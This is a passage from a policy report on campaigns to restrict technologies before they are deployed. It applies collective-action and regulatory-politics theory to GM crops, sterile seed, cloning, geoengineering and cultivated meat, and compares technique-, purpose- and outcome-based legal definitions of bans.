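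Large groups can get round this problem by offering members benefits that outsiders cannot have, such as insurance or legal help. Olson thought that many lobbies were by-products of organisations that people had joined for such benefits. An organisation that already exists for another purpose can start campaigning on a new technology fairly easily, which mattered for cloning.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by who pays and who gains. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book, lists the four kinds of politics that result. Applied to a ban, they look like this:

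| | Many people each bear a little of the cost | A few bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people each gain a little** | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise | Entrepreneurial politics: opponents organise, and somebody has to rouse the public |
| **A few gain a lot** | Client politics: supporters organise and meet little resistance | Interest group politics: two organised sides fight |

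A campaign against an established industry usually faces entrepreneurial politics, where a restriction benefits many people but its costs fall on a few. Campaigners who start early hope for majoritarian politics, where costs and benefits are both widely spread, because the few who would bear the costs do not exist yet.

Wilson did not think his grid explained everything. He wrote that a single explanation of regulatory politics would be about as useful as a single explanation of disease, and he gave considerable weight to ideas. DeLong also reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Anticipatory campaigns are normally in that situation. The introduction to Lazard's edited collection of articles on geoengineering describes the interests of countries and industries as still unformed and changing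 quickly.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter, offers a partial answer by sorting groups according to whether they are organised, on the grounds that politics helps to decide who bears the burden. An organised group knows its interests and can turn them into a practical programme, act together, and reward or punish politicians. The chapter's example of an unorganised group is the future victims of gun violence, who do not know who they are. The same is true of most future users of an unreleased technology and of the people it may harm. The chapter adds that politicians sometimes look after an unorganised public if they expect it to be angry at the next election.

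### Do people fight harder to keep what they have?

A second argument for the theory comes from psychology. If losses hurt more than equal gains please, people who already profit from a technology should resist a ban more fiercely than people who only hope to profit from it. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh, on average, 1.955 times as much as equal gains, so losing $100 weighs about as much as gaining $196.

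The finding may not hold for the general public. Wang and Camerer (2024) tested 3,000 Americans in three representative surveys and found that about half were willing to accept gambles that would lose them money on average. Most earlier results came from laboratories and students. Camerer co-wrote both papers.

Evidence on political behaviour is also mixed. In *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, Miller and Krosnick describe a field experiment in which a lobbying organisation sent potential donors different versions of a letter. More people gave money when the letter warned of unwelcome changes in policy. But Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson point out that people in the same experiment were more likely to contact the president when the letter described an opportunity.

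The theory does not need loss aversion. Suppose an established firm would certainly lose $10 million, while a start-up has a 10 per cent chance of making $10 million. The start-up's stake is worth $1 million on average, a tenth of the firm's. If loss aversion doubles the weight of the firm's loss, the gap becomes about twentyfold, but most of it still comes from the start-up's uncertainty. An established firm also has income to spend on lobbying, and employees and customers who can write to their representatives.

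### Making the list

The theory becomes useful when a campaigner uses it to draw up lists of names. The lists should be based on the exact act the ban would forbid, because a small change in the ban's wording can bring in a new set of opponents.

1. **List those who gain now.** Include sellers, suppliers, trained staff and users. A company selling an earlier version belongs here if the ban would cut off its next product, as a ban on more powerful models would for AI companies.
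2. **List those who expect to gain.** Note how soon, how likely they think it is, and whether they already have an organisation.
3. **List those who would gain from the ban.** Sellers of a rival product are the obvious candidates.
4. **Write down where each has political influence.** A company may be powerful in one capital and have no voters, employees or customers in the place that decides.

A large benefit to society does not necessarily put anyone on the first two lists, and people do not lobby very hard for a gain they cannot collect. AI Impacts argues that faster trials of Covid vaccines could have saved many lives, but that it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna could have made money from saving them, since demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly.

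The theory could be that an empty first list is necessary for a campaign to succeed, that it is sufficient, or only that it helps.

### Modified seed had an industry but few European growers

An anticipatory campaign can win even where people are already earning money from the technology, as European campaigners did against genetically modified crops. James (1999), in *Global Review of Commercialized Transgenic Crops*, estimated worldwide sales at $75 million in 1995, $670 million in 1997 and between $2.1 billion and $2.3 billion in 1999. James chaired an organisation that promotes the crops, so he had no reason to understate sales. By 1999 half of the American soya crop and about 90 per cent of Argentina's was modified. That year, five European governments announced that they would block new approvals.

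Almost none of this money came from European fields. James counted 28.7 million hectares in the United States, against 30,000 in Spain and about a thousand each in France and Portugal. European shoppers had little to gain either. James wrote that the benefits had gone to growers. He hoped that a later generation of more nutritious crops would improve consumers' opinions.

So a campaign can succeed even if the technology has incumbents somewhere. An anticipatory campaign faces none in the place that decides, almost by definition, because nobody there uses the technology yet. Europe was a partial exception, since some of the large seed companies were European and had staff and lobbyists there, even though they sold most of their modified seed elsewhere. Campaigns against technologies already in use can succeed despite local incumbents, as when Germany closed nuclear plants that were running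 and that their owners wanted to keep.

### Sterile seeds

The case of sterile-seed technology looks like another defeat for a powerful industry. The idea is to sell a crop that grows and yields normally but whose seeds will not germinate, so that farmers have to buy new seed every year. In the best-known design, engineers give the plant a gene for a toxin that kills the embryo late in the seed's development, along with a piece of DNA that keeps the gene switched off. Before selling the seed, the company soaks it in a chemical that makes the cells cut that piece out. The farmer's crop still yields normally, but the toxin kills the embryos in the seeds it produces.

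The US Department of Agriculture and the American seed company Delta & Pine Land patented one such system. In spring 1998 Monsanto, the largest seller of modified crops, announced plans to merge with Delta & Pine Land. Campaigners called the technology "Terminator" and argued that it would ruin poor farmers who replant part of each harvest.

The companies gave way one by one. AstraZeneca wrote in February 1999 that it had abandoned the technology, according to the Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group. In April Monsanto promised to wait for an independent review. In June Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity that had long worked on farming in poor countries, raised his concerns with Monsanto's board. On 4 October Monsanto's chief executive publicly committed in reply not to sell sterile seed.

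The reply shows how little Monsanto was giving up. In *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, Shapiro (1999) noted that the company did not yet own any sterile-seed technology, called its usefulness speculative, and said it was at least five years from any possible sale. He kept open the option of systems that switch off only the added trait and leave the seed fertile. Monsanto already had a cheaper way to stop replanting in the United States, where farmers who bought its modified seed had to sign an agreement not to save any.

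Monsanto had a great deal to lose on its other products. Graham, in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, writes that the company's image and share price were suffering and that potential foreign partners might have been scared off, though he gives most weight to Conway's rebuke. Down To Earth's *Going slow on terminators* (1999) reports that some experts suspected Monsanto feared American farmers would turn away from modified seed altogether. Shapiro's letter mentions advice from "our very important grower constituency".

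Monsanto was therefore an incumbent in modified seed but only hoped to profit from sterile seed, which was endangering its existing business. This case is consistent with the claim that incumbents must be absent, since nobody was earning anything from sterile seed. But it shows that a company's size is a poor guide to how hard it will fight, because a rich company may drop a doubtful project more readily than a small one that has nothing else.

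In May 2000 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity made a recommendation on sterile seeds and related technologies. Under the text in the Convention's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*, governments should approve no field tests until adequate data can justify them, and no commercial use until strictly controlled assessments have covered the effects on wildlife, food supplies and human health. The recommendation has no penalty attached, though people usually call it a moratorium. The ETC Group (2000) complained that delegates from a minority of rich countries had prevented a ban.

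GMWatch's *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology* reports that the International Seed Federation endorsed sterile seeds in 2003, in a paper co-written by a Monsanto employee. Companies later argued that sterility would stop modified trees from spreading their genes. The World Rainforest Movement reports that the convention's eighth meeting, in 2006, kept the recommendation in place. A year later Monsanto finally bought Delta & Pine Land, so it could no longer say that it had no sterile seed technology to sell. No company is known to have put sterile seed on the market since.

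It is hard to say how much of this restraint the campaign caused. The product might never have worked well enough to sell, and in rich countries contracts and patents already gave seed companies much of the same protection. In poor countries, where nobody could enforce such contracts on millions of small farms, sterile seed would have been more valuable to a seed company and more harmful to its customers.

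### An empty list is not enough

Of the cases in this report, reproductive cloning had the fewest people already profiting from it, yet its opponents still did not get a federal law in the United States. Universities, biotechnology companies and patients fought a wider bill that also covered research, though hardly any of them were making money from cloning. According to Olson's theory, these groups should have struggled to organise because their gains were uncertain and in the future, but they did not.

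The by-product argument explains why. Patients' associations, which people had joined to deal with a disease, already had members, offices and contacts in Congress. The biotechnology industry had a trade body that lobbied on dozens of subjects. Neither had to build a new organisation to lobby for cloned stem cells. Campaigners should therefore take a prospective beneficiary with an existing organisation almost as seriously as an incumbent.

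Finding that nobody profits from a technology yet also doesn't give politicians a reason to restrict it. The bill that would have banned only the implanting of cloned embryos threatened nobody's livelihood, but it failed because opponents of all cloning thought it was worse than no law. Wilson would call this majoritarian politics, in which no small group has a financial reason to push a bill through.

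Geoengineering had no industry either until very recently, and the campaign against it got tests cancelled but produced no treaty. Green Prophet, an environmental news site, reports that the geoengineering company Stardust has now raised $75 million, including $60 million in a single round led by the venture fund Lowercarbon Capital. Other investors include Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family. Stardust has hired the Washington lobbying firm Holland & Knight while it seeks a regulatory framework and possibly government contracts.

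Stardust has sold nothing, so it is still a prospective beneficiary. But its investors will get nothing back if governments ban the technology, and a single company with that much at stake can solve Olson's problem by paying for lobbying itself. Before 2022, most of the people who wanted outdoor tests worked at universities, which dislike bad publicity and rarely hire lobbyists for one experiment. Stardust may still favor some rules, because a government is unlikely to buy a cooling system that it has no legal way to approve.

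### Cultivated meat and the rival product

Makers of cultivated meat take cells from a live animal and grow them into tissue in a nutrient liquid, so nobody has to slaughter the animal. Livestock farmers belong on the third list because this product might replace theirs. No group in the cloning or geoengineering cases had a comparable financial interest in a ban.

Italy banned the production and sale of cultivated meat in late 2023. Coldiretti, the country's largest farmers' organisation, had campaigned for the law. No company yet had permission to sell cultivated meat anywhere in the European Union, so the ban removed no existing products from sale in Italy.

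American companies had got slightly further. In summer 2023 the US Department of Agriculture let two Californian start-ups sell cultivated chicken, and two restaurants briefly served it. The following year Florida and Alabama became the first states to ban the product. Florida's cattle association supported its state's ban. Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat* lists six more: Mississippi, Montana, Indiana, Nebraska, Texas and South Dakota. Nebraska classifies cultivated meat as "adulterated" food. In South Dakota the governor vetoed a permanent ban, and legislators then passed a temporary one, shortened from ten years to five.

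As of April 2026, nobody was producing cultivated meat for sale in the United States. The nearest thing to a retail launch was a one-day sale in November 2025, when a shop in Berkeley, California, sold meatballs made of plant protein and cultivated pork fat at $13.99 for eight, according to Opeyemi in *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves*.

These bans come close to client politics on Wilson's grid. Ranchers have land, votes and associations in the states concerned. The companies that would lose are few and mostly elsewhere, and the shoppers who might have liked meat that was cheaper or less harmful to animals have never tasted it. The start-up UPSIDE Foods challenged Florida's law in court. Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2026, rejecting the argument that federal inspection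 law overrides it.

Livestock money does not fully explain the bans. All eight states had Republican governors when they passed their bans, and the federal health department now supports the bans. It lists them among the results of Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health campaign, according to US News & World Report's *States Try to Snuff Out Lab-Grown Meat Before It Really Starts* (2026). Kansas and Oklahoma, which have large cattle industries and many Republican voters, are not among the eight. Scott-Reid (2025) reports in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading* that some ranchers have spoken out against the bans.

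Campaigners with other motives can use the support of an industry that backs a ban to protect its sales. But the industry will want the ban worded to suit that aim, and may lose interest if it invests in the new technology itself.

### What survives of the theory

Filling in the lists for each case gives the following picture:

| Act | Already gaining | Expecting to gain | Would profit from a ban | Result |
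|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanting cloned embryos (US) | Nobody | Almost nobody | Nobody | No federal ban |
| Cloning embryos for research (US) | Almost nobody | Universities, biotechnology firms, patients | Nobody obvious | No federal ban |
| Growing modified crops (Europe) | A few farmers, and seed firms selling mostly abroad | Seed firms | Perhaps organic farmers | Very little growing for over 25 years |
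| Importing modified feed (Europe) | Livestock farmers and traders | The same | Perhaps growers of other feed | Imports continued |
| Selling sterile seed | Nobody | Some seed firms | Nobody obvious | Never sold, as far as anyone knows |
| Outdoor geoengineering tests | Nobody, then Make Sunsets on a tiny scale | Researchers, and since 2023 Stardust | Nobody obvious | Three tests cancelled, few laws |
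| Selling cultivated meat (eight US states) | Two start-ups, briefly | Start-ups | Livestock producers | Banned, in three states temporarily |

The most one can claim is that the absence of incumbents helps a campaign succeed. It wasn't necessary for modified crops, unless one counts only incumbents with influence where the decision is made, and it wasn't enough for cloning or geoengineering.

The best support for this claim is the contrast in Europe between growing modified crops and importing modified feed. The technology, campaigners, period and governments were much the same, but many farmers relied on the feed and few relied on growing the crops. Even this comparison is imperfect, because shoppers don't see the feed, so it would have attracted less protest regardless of who profited.

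The table cannot show how much the absence of incumbents helps, because somebody picked its seven acts after the results were known, as with the lists of restraint discussed earlier. The theory can also become impossible to refute, since one can usually find someone who profited after a failed campaign, and it is easy to decide after a successful one that the losers had no real influence. A list of who profits tests the theory only if someone writes it before the decision.

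A fair test would need such lists for many new campaigns. The theory would be wrong if campaigns that incumbents opposed won about as often as similar campaigns they didn't oppose. It would also be doubtful if governments regularly banned uses that local people depended on while permitting uses that nobody had taken up.

Two smaller tests will come sooner. Indiana's moratorium on cultivated meat ends in June 2027 and the Texas ban in September 2027. If legislators let both lapse even though cattle associations are asking them to renew, rival producers matter less than they seemed to in the first round of bans. And if several governments outlaw outdoor geoengineering while Stardust is lobbying them, a well-funded prospective beneficiary is a weaker obstacle to a ban than it seemed to be in the cloning case. An increase in geoengineering field tests would fit the theory but would be much weaker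 evidence, since a run of deadly heatwaves could also cause one without any lobbying.

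## Writing the definition: by technique, by purpose or by outcome

The wording of a ban affects who will oppose it and determines whether the ban still applies once somebody finds another way of doing the same thing. The wording is especially hard to get right before a technology is deployed, because the campaign's lawyers have to describe something that few people have made and that may look quite different when it arrives.

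There are three basic ways to write the definition. A technique-based definition names the method by which people make or do a thing. A purpose-based definition turns on what the actor intends. An outcome-based definition names the resulting product, property, capability or effect, however somebody reaches it. A ban on cloning babies could use any of them:

| Definition | Possible wording | Typical failure |
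|---|---|---|
| Technique | Nobody may put the nucleus of a body cell into an emptied egg | Somebody clones by another method, such as splitting an embryo in two |
| Purpose | Nobody may create an embryo in order to copy a person | The laboratory denies that it wants a baby and says it is doing research |
| Outcome | Nobody may produce a child with the same genes as another person | Nobody has broken the law until the child is born |

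Many laws mix the three. The Council of Europe's protocol on cloning forbids interventions "seeking" to create a genetically identical human being, so it names an outcome but applies before any clone is born. It also defines "genetically identical" as having the same nuclear genes. A clone gets a little extra DNA from outside the egg's nucleus, so without this definition a lawyer could have argued that no clone is identical to the original.

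Waiting for the outcome is most dangerous when the outcome would itself be the disaster, which is one of the difficulties in defining superintelligence.

### Fertilisation and the British cloning laws

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to create a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Act described an embryo as a "live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", as quoted by the law reporter ICLR in its entry on *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, the case that later tested this wording.

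Parliament had also tried to rule out one form of cloning. The 1990 Act barred the regulator from ever licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell. But the scientists who made Dolly replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, so the prohibition did not cover their technique. Their method also involved no fertilisation, which left it unclear whether the Act applied to a cloned embryo at all.

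The government thought that the Act covered cloned embryos. Lord Hunt, a health minister, told the House of Lords that lawyers had advised in 1997 that the courts would follow the Act's purpose over its literal words (Hansard, 2001). The government therefore relied on the regulator to refuse a licence to anyone who wanted to clone a baby. Several experts, including a former attorney general and a member of the regulator, had warned that the Act did not cover cloned embryos.

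The ProLife Alliance, which opposed all human cloning, took the government to court and argued that the experts were right. The High Court agreed on 15 November 2001. Hunt told the Lords that, as a result, anyone could now create a cloned embryo without a licence, either for research or to produce a baby. The day before he spoke, an American company had announced that it had cloned human embryos.

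The government introduced a bill on 21 November, the Lords passed it on 26 November and the Commons on 29 November, according to the notes in Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*. It became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) made it an offence to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

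The Act mentions cloning only in its title. Hunt said that such terms "mean different things to different people" in a fast-moving science. The definition is still technique-based, but it names the permitted technique, fertilisation, and forbids every other one. It would therefore have covered any new method of cloning without fertilisation. The 1990 Act covered the splitting of fertilised embryos, and the regulator had already said that it would not license splitting for fertility treatment.

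The 2001 Act covered only embryos placed in a woman. Baroness Knight complained in the same debate that somebody could still put a cloned embryo into an animal or an artificial womb, or export it to a clinic abroad. She also doubted that a court would count an embryo made from a human cell and an animal's egg as human. Hunt said that the bill was never meant to be comprehensive. Artificial wombs were a remote prospect in 2001, as cloning an adult mammal had been in 1990. The Act also banned some procedures that are not cloning, such as implanting an egg stimulated to develop without sperm.

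Meanwhile the government appealed, and on 18 January 2002 the Court of Appeal ruled in its favour. According to *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, the judges were willing to adopt a "strained" reading of an Act if the wording allowed it and it was plainly necessary to carry out Parliament's intention.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached the same result in March 2003. As *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* summarises the ruling, the words "where fertilisation is complete" settled when the law began to protect an embryo, and did not limit which embryos it protected. Lord Bingham thought that if courts always read laws literally, drafters would feel obliged to provide for every contingency, and judges might still frustrate what Parliament wanted.

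In reading the law this way, the judges asked what Parliament had wanted to achieve, whereas a purpose-based definition requires a court to find out what the accused wanted.

The Lords reasoned in part that Parliament in 1990 did not know that an embryo could exist without fertilisation. A critic in Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* called this "complete rubbish" and pointed out that a government-commissioned report had discussed the possibility in 1984. If so, Parliament could have written a broader definition, and the judges corrected an avoidable mistake.

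The ruling was a defeat for the campaigners who had brought the case. Cloned embryos were again covered by the 1990 Act, so the regulator could license research on them, and it first did so in 2004. A campaign that wants a ban should not rely on judges to correct the wording. In the British case, this took 16 months and three courts, and the first court refused to do it. Judges are also often reluctant to stretch a criminal offence beyond its plain words.

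In 2008 the UK Parliament replaced the emergency Act with a list of what doctors may place in a woman. A "permitted embryo" must come from a permitted egg and permitted sperm, with no altered DNA in its cells and no cells added from elsewhere. Ministers can extend the list by regulation, but only to allow processes that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which a mother passes on through the DNA outside the nucleus. Parliament approved such regulations in 2015. Because the treatment would have stayed illegal without any action by its opponents, the doctors who had developed it had to persuade legislators before they could use it.

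### Older mutation breeding and gene editing

The European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) also regulated by method. It defined a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. It exempted plants made by mutagenesis, the process of causing mutations in an organism's own DNA. Breeders had used mutagenesis for decades, exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keeping the useful plants.

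Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which spread in the 2010s, let scientists cut DNA at a chosen place. The cell repairs the cut imperfectly, which leaves a mutation there. This looks like mutagenesis too, so companies hoped the exemption covered it. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several other groups argued that it did not, and a French court asked the EU's Court of Justice to decide.

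In January 2018 the court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Michal Bobek, sided with the companies. He found no basis for limiting the exemption to techniques that existed in 2001, according to Sidley's *EU's highest court rules on the regulatory framework* (2018). The European Commission told the court that legislators had never meant to regulate mutagenesis.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 25 July 2018 that all organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs. Its *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) explains that the directive's obligations exempt only techniques that people have conventionally used and that "have a long safety record". Gene editing had no such record, so it was not exempt. Sidley notes that the ruling contradicted the position of the Commission and of all six governments that took part.

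The ruling made the 2001 directive work much like the British emergency Act, exempting a few old methods and regulating everything newer. Opponents of genetically modified crops thus gained regulation of a technology the directive had never mentioned, without having to win a vote.

But the wider restriction was hard to enforce. In 2023 the EU's network of GMO laboratories reported that no test can distinguish a gene-edited plant from a natural or ordinarily bred plant with identical DNA. An inspector testing imported wheat could find an inserted bacterial gene, but might be unable to tell whether a small mutation was deliberate. The inspector would have to trust the documents, and some exporting countries do not require anyone to record such edits.

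### Counting changes to the DNA

In 2019, governments asked the Commission to study the problem. The Commission concluded in 2021 that the GMO laws were not suitable for some of the new genomic techniques, the EU's name for gene editing and similar methods developed after the 2001 directive. It proposed a new law in 2023, and the European Parliament adopted the final text on 17 June 2026.

European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are those that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and they escape the GMO rules. To qualify, a plant must meet the following limits:

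1. If scientists changed the plant's own DNA at chosen places, each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Deletions can be any length. There may be no more than three such changes in any sequence that codes for a protein.
2. If scientists added DNA, it must be a continuous piece from a plant that breeders could cross with the crop. It must not interrupt one of the crop's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists among those plants. Similar conditions apply to replacing or rearranging longer pieces.
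3. The total number of changes may not exceed 20 for each copy of the genome. A plant with two copies can therefore have up to 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, can have up to 120.

A plant cannot be in category 1 if the developer intended the changes to make it tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticidal substance. According to the regulation's preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or more spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". The exclusion nevertheless applies only to edited plants, and breeders can still sell tolerant varieties produced by older methods.

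The EU regulation classifies plants by technique, outcome and purpose, although The Brussels Times reports the official view that the EU will now regulate plants by their final characteristics and not by the process used to create them. A plant comes under the regulation because of the technique used to create it. The number and type of changes usually decide its category, but the developer's intention can exclude it from the more lightly regulated one. A developer cannot simply deny intending to create herbicide tolerance, because the application must include scientific evidence linking each change to the intended trait.

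Developers must apply before they release the plant. For a field trial, they apply to a national authority, which has 30 working days to report on whether the plant qualifies. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object, but only on the ground that the plant does not meet the conditions. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the EU's food safety agency and prepares the decision. This procedure leaves much less room for political disputes than the older rules, under which a single objection could start a long one about whether Europeans wanted the crop.

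Seed bags for category 1 plants must carry a label and the plants' details go into a public database, but food made from them needs no GMO label. Organic farmers may not use these plants. Countries lose the right, gained in 2015, to ban such crops from their fields on grounds such as farm policy. They keep that right for category 2 plants, which are all the others made by these techniques and still need authorisation and labelling.

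### One cabbage under three sets of rules

Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, had a gene-edited cabbage in his garden when the Court of Justice ruled in 2018. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he told *Nature*, as quoted by EU Law Analysis (2018). He wondered whether he had to remove it.

Suppose that a cabbage like his has a single deletion and no foreign DNA. The table compares it with three variants.

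| Cabbage | 2001 directive, before the ruling | After the 2018 ruling | From 17 July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deletion made by gene editing | Disputed | Regulated as a GMO | Category 1, once an authority has verified it |
| The same deletion caused by radiation | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| An edit intended to give herbicide tolerance | Disputed | Regulated as a GMO | Category 2, with GMO rules |
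| An added bacterial gene | Regulated as a GMO | Regulated as a GMO | Regulated as a GMO |

The edited cabbage and the irradiated one could have the same DNA, but after 2018 the law treated them very differently. From 2028 it will treat them almost alike, except that the edited cabbage will need verification, its seed will have to be labelled, and organic farmers will not be allowed to grow it. Until then, according to the European Commission, edited plants remain subject to the existing rules. Jansson would therefore have had to wait ten years for his cabbage to stop being regulated as a GMO, and someone would still have to apply for its new status.

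The regulation narrows Europe's restriction on growing modified crops, but not for the crops that campaigners fought in the 1990s. Those mostly had inserted genes for herbicide tolerance or insect resistance, and both the method and the traits keep them under the stricter rules. For future plants, Testbiotech, a campaign group that opposed the regulation, cites estimates in *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* that more than 90 per cent of those made with the new techniques could reach the market without a mandatory environmental risk assessment.

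### The case against counting

Opponents argue that the number of changes is a poor measure of danger. In taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*, the lawyer Gerd Winter says that even a small change can greatly affect how a plant functions. Testbiotech adds that developers could use AI to design plants that stay within the numerical limits and still pose serious environmental risks.

Winter is right about small changes, but the same is true of mutations from ordinary breeding, which nobody counts. The limits are meant to measure how similar a plant is to conventional ones, and it is a separate claim that similar plants carry similar risks. That claim is fairly convincing for a cabbage with one deletion but weaker for a wheat plant with 100 carefully chosen edits, because random mutation would be very unlikely to produce that combination, even if it could produce each edit separately.

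The Commission can change the limits without a new law if science shows that they no longer reflect what nature or breeding can produce. It must first publish a report with the evidence. This allows the definition to be updated as the science changes, but campaigners will have to follow a technical process that rarely makes the news.

The EU published the regulation on 26 June 2026 and it took effect on 16 July, but most of it will not apply for another two years (Mondaq, *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force*, 2026). It already faces two court challenges. Eight companies and four farming associations, led by German organic producers, filed one on 21 September, and Slovakia has filed the other (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*).

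The Slovak lawsuit relies on the 2018 ruling that gene-edited plants are GMOs, according to SAFE (2026), a food-safety campaign group. This argument looks weak on its own because the judges were interpreting the 2001 directive, which legislators are free to change. The new regulation also still defines edited plants as genetically modified, but exempts some of them. Slovakia will probably need to show that the exemption breaks a higher rule, such as the EU's treaty duties to protect consumers and the environment. The court must first decide whether to admit the German-led group's case, taz reports. Companies and associations, unlike governments, usually have to show that an EU law affects them personally.

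### Blinding lasers and designed function

In October 1995, governments agreed on a protocol against blinding laser weapons, before any army was known to have used one. It prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed", as at least one of their combat functions, to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. It also prohibits transferring these weapons to anyone else, but it does not prohibit making them.

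This definition is close to a purpose-based one, but it concerns the designer's purpose, not the user's. The designer's purpose is easier to check because an inspector can examine a laser's power, wavelength and aiming system, as well as the manual's targeting instructions for soldiers.

The wording also kept powerful opponents out of the dispute. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A technique-based ban on battlefield lasers would have threatened all this equipment, and an outcome-based ban on blinding people would have made a soldier liable for accidentally blinding someone with a rangefinder. The protocol explicitly excludes blindness as an incidental effect of legitimate use.

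That exception is also the protocol's weakness. Some armies have "dazzlers", lasers designed to overwhelm a person's sight temporarily, but these can permanently damage the eyes at short range. A government could build a strong one and insist that its designers never meant to blind anyone. No country admits to having a weapon that the protocol forbids, but this may be partly because armies have cheaper ways to disable people.

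### A speed limit used to control noise

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for about six months and received thousands of complaints. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over US land without special permission. No airline was yet carrying passengers at supersonic speed, and Concorde entered service in 1976.

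The agency wanted to prevent noise, but it set a limit on speed. Speed was more practical because a pilot can read it from an instrument and nobody has to put microphones along the route. An airline also knew in advance whether a flight would be legal. The rule was so clear that it lasted for more than 50 years with very little dispute about its meaning.

The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land also prohibited flights that would have disturbed nobody. At certain speeds and altitudes, the atmosphere bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft in this way in January 2025 and reported no audible boom below. Engineers can also shape an aircraft to soften the boom, but for decades they had little commercial reason to try, because the ban applied to quiet supersonic airliners too.

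In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the speed limit and develop a noise standard, and the agency has been replacing the old rule since. A noise standard is closer to what people object to, but it is harder to write. Officials have to choose how loud is too loud and where and in what weather to measure the noise, and they need data from flights that the old rule mostly prevented. The speed limit was a good substitute for a noise limit only while every supersonic flight seemed likely to produce an audible boom.

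### Intent in the American geoengineering bans

Tennessee's ban on solar geoengineering defines prohibited releases by their purpose and covers releases "by any means". A company therefore cannot avoid the ban by adopting a new technique, such as switching from balloons to aircraft or from sulphur to silica.

The test of purpose is useful because power stations, ships and airliners all release substances that affect the climate. Without it, a ban on releasing such substances would apply to most of the economy.

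But the law works best against people who advertise their purpose. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits", so it could hardly deny that it wants to cool the Earth. SCoPEx would have been a harder case, because its test would have been too small to change the temperature detectably. The defence could say that the purpose was to learn about particles, and the prosecution could reply that the scientists were interested in them only because they reflect sunlight. Stardust could make a similar defence of its white-smoke release. No court is known to have decided such a case.

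A legislature could avoid the argument about intent by banning releases of more than a set mass of listed materials above a set altitude. Inspectors could weigh the material before launch. But a list has the same weakness as a technique-based definition, since a law that named only sulphur dioxide would not cover Stardust's silica particles. One solution is to keep a broad purpose test for the offence and also require anyone planning a large release to report it in advance, whatever its stated purpose.

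### A drafter's checklist

Before choosing a definition, a drafter should list a dozen acts that someone might attempt, including some that are not yet possible, and decide which the ban should cover. The drafter can then check the draft against that list with four questions.

1. What does somebody have to measure? The answer could be a method, a speed, a number of changes or a state of mind. If it is a substitute for the real harm, as speed was for noise, the drafter should ask what invention would separate the two. If it is a method, the drafter should find out whether the finished product shows any trace of it.
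2. When can they measure it? Officials can check an edited plant's DNA before anyone sows it, but they cannot confirm that a child is a clone until there is an embryo or a child to test. If the harm would be irreversible, the offence should begin at an earlier step, such as implantation, or the law should require permission before that step.
3. Who does the measuring, and who has to prove the point? Under the 2026 regulation, the developer has to supply the evidence that a plant qualifies for the lighter rules. Under a purpose-based criminal law, the prosecutor usually has to prove what the accused intended. A regulator also needs the staff, equipment and legal right to inspect.
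4. Who must act when a new method appears? If the law lists forbidden methods, a new one is legal until campaigners persuade the legislature to add it. If the law lists permitted methods, a new one is illegal until its inventors persuade somebody to allow it. The second kind of list gives a campaign much better protection, but it will also block harmless inventions, so it needs a named body that can add to the list, a deadline for decisions and a published standard of evidence.

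## Winning support before there is harm to show

Legislators are unlikely to pass even a well-drafted ban unless enough people want it. A campaign to restrict a technology before it is deployed has no victims to present, so it has to win that support in another way.

### Substitutes for victims

Campaigners can use a trigger event from another subject. Mad cow disease (BSE) had nothing to do with genetic modification; it spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other animals. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. France had its own scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood. Bonny (2003) argues in *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* that such cases convinced people that companies and officials sometimes ignored health risks to protect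 their own interests. Opponents of modified crops could then ask why the public should trust the same officials about those crops.

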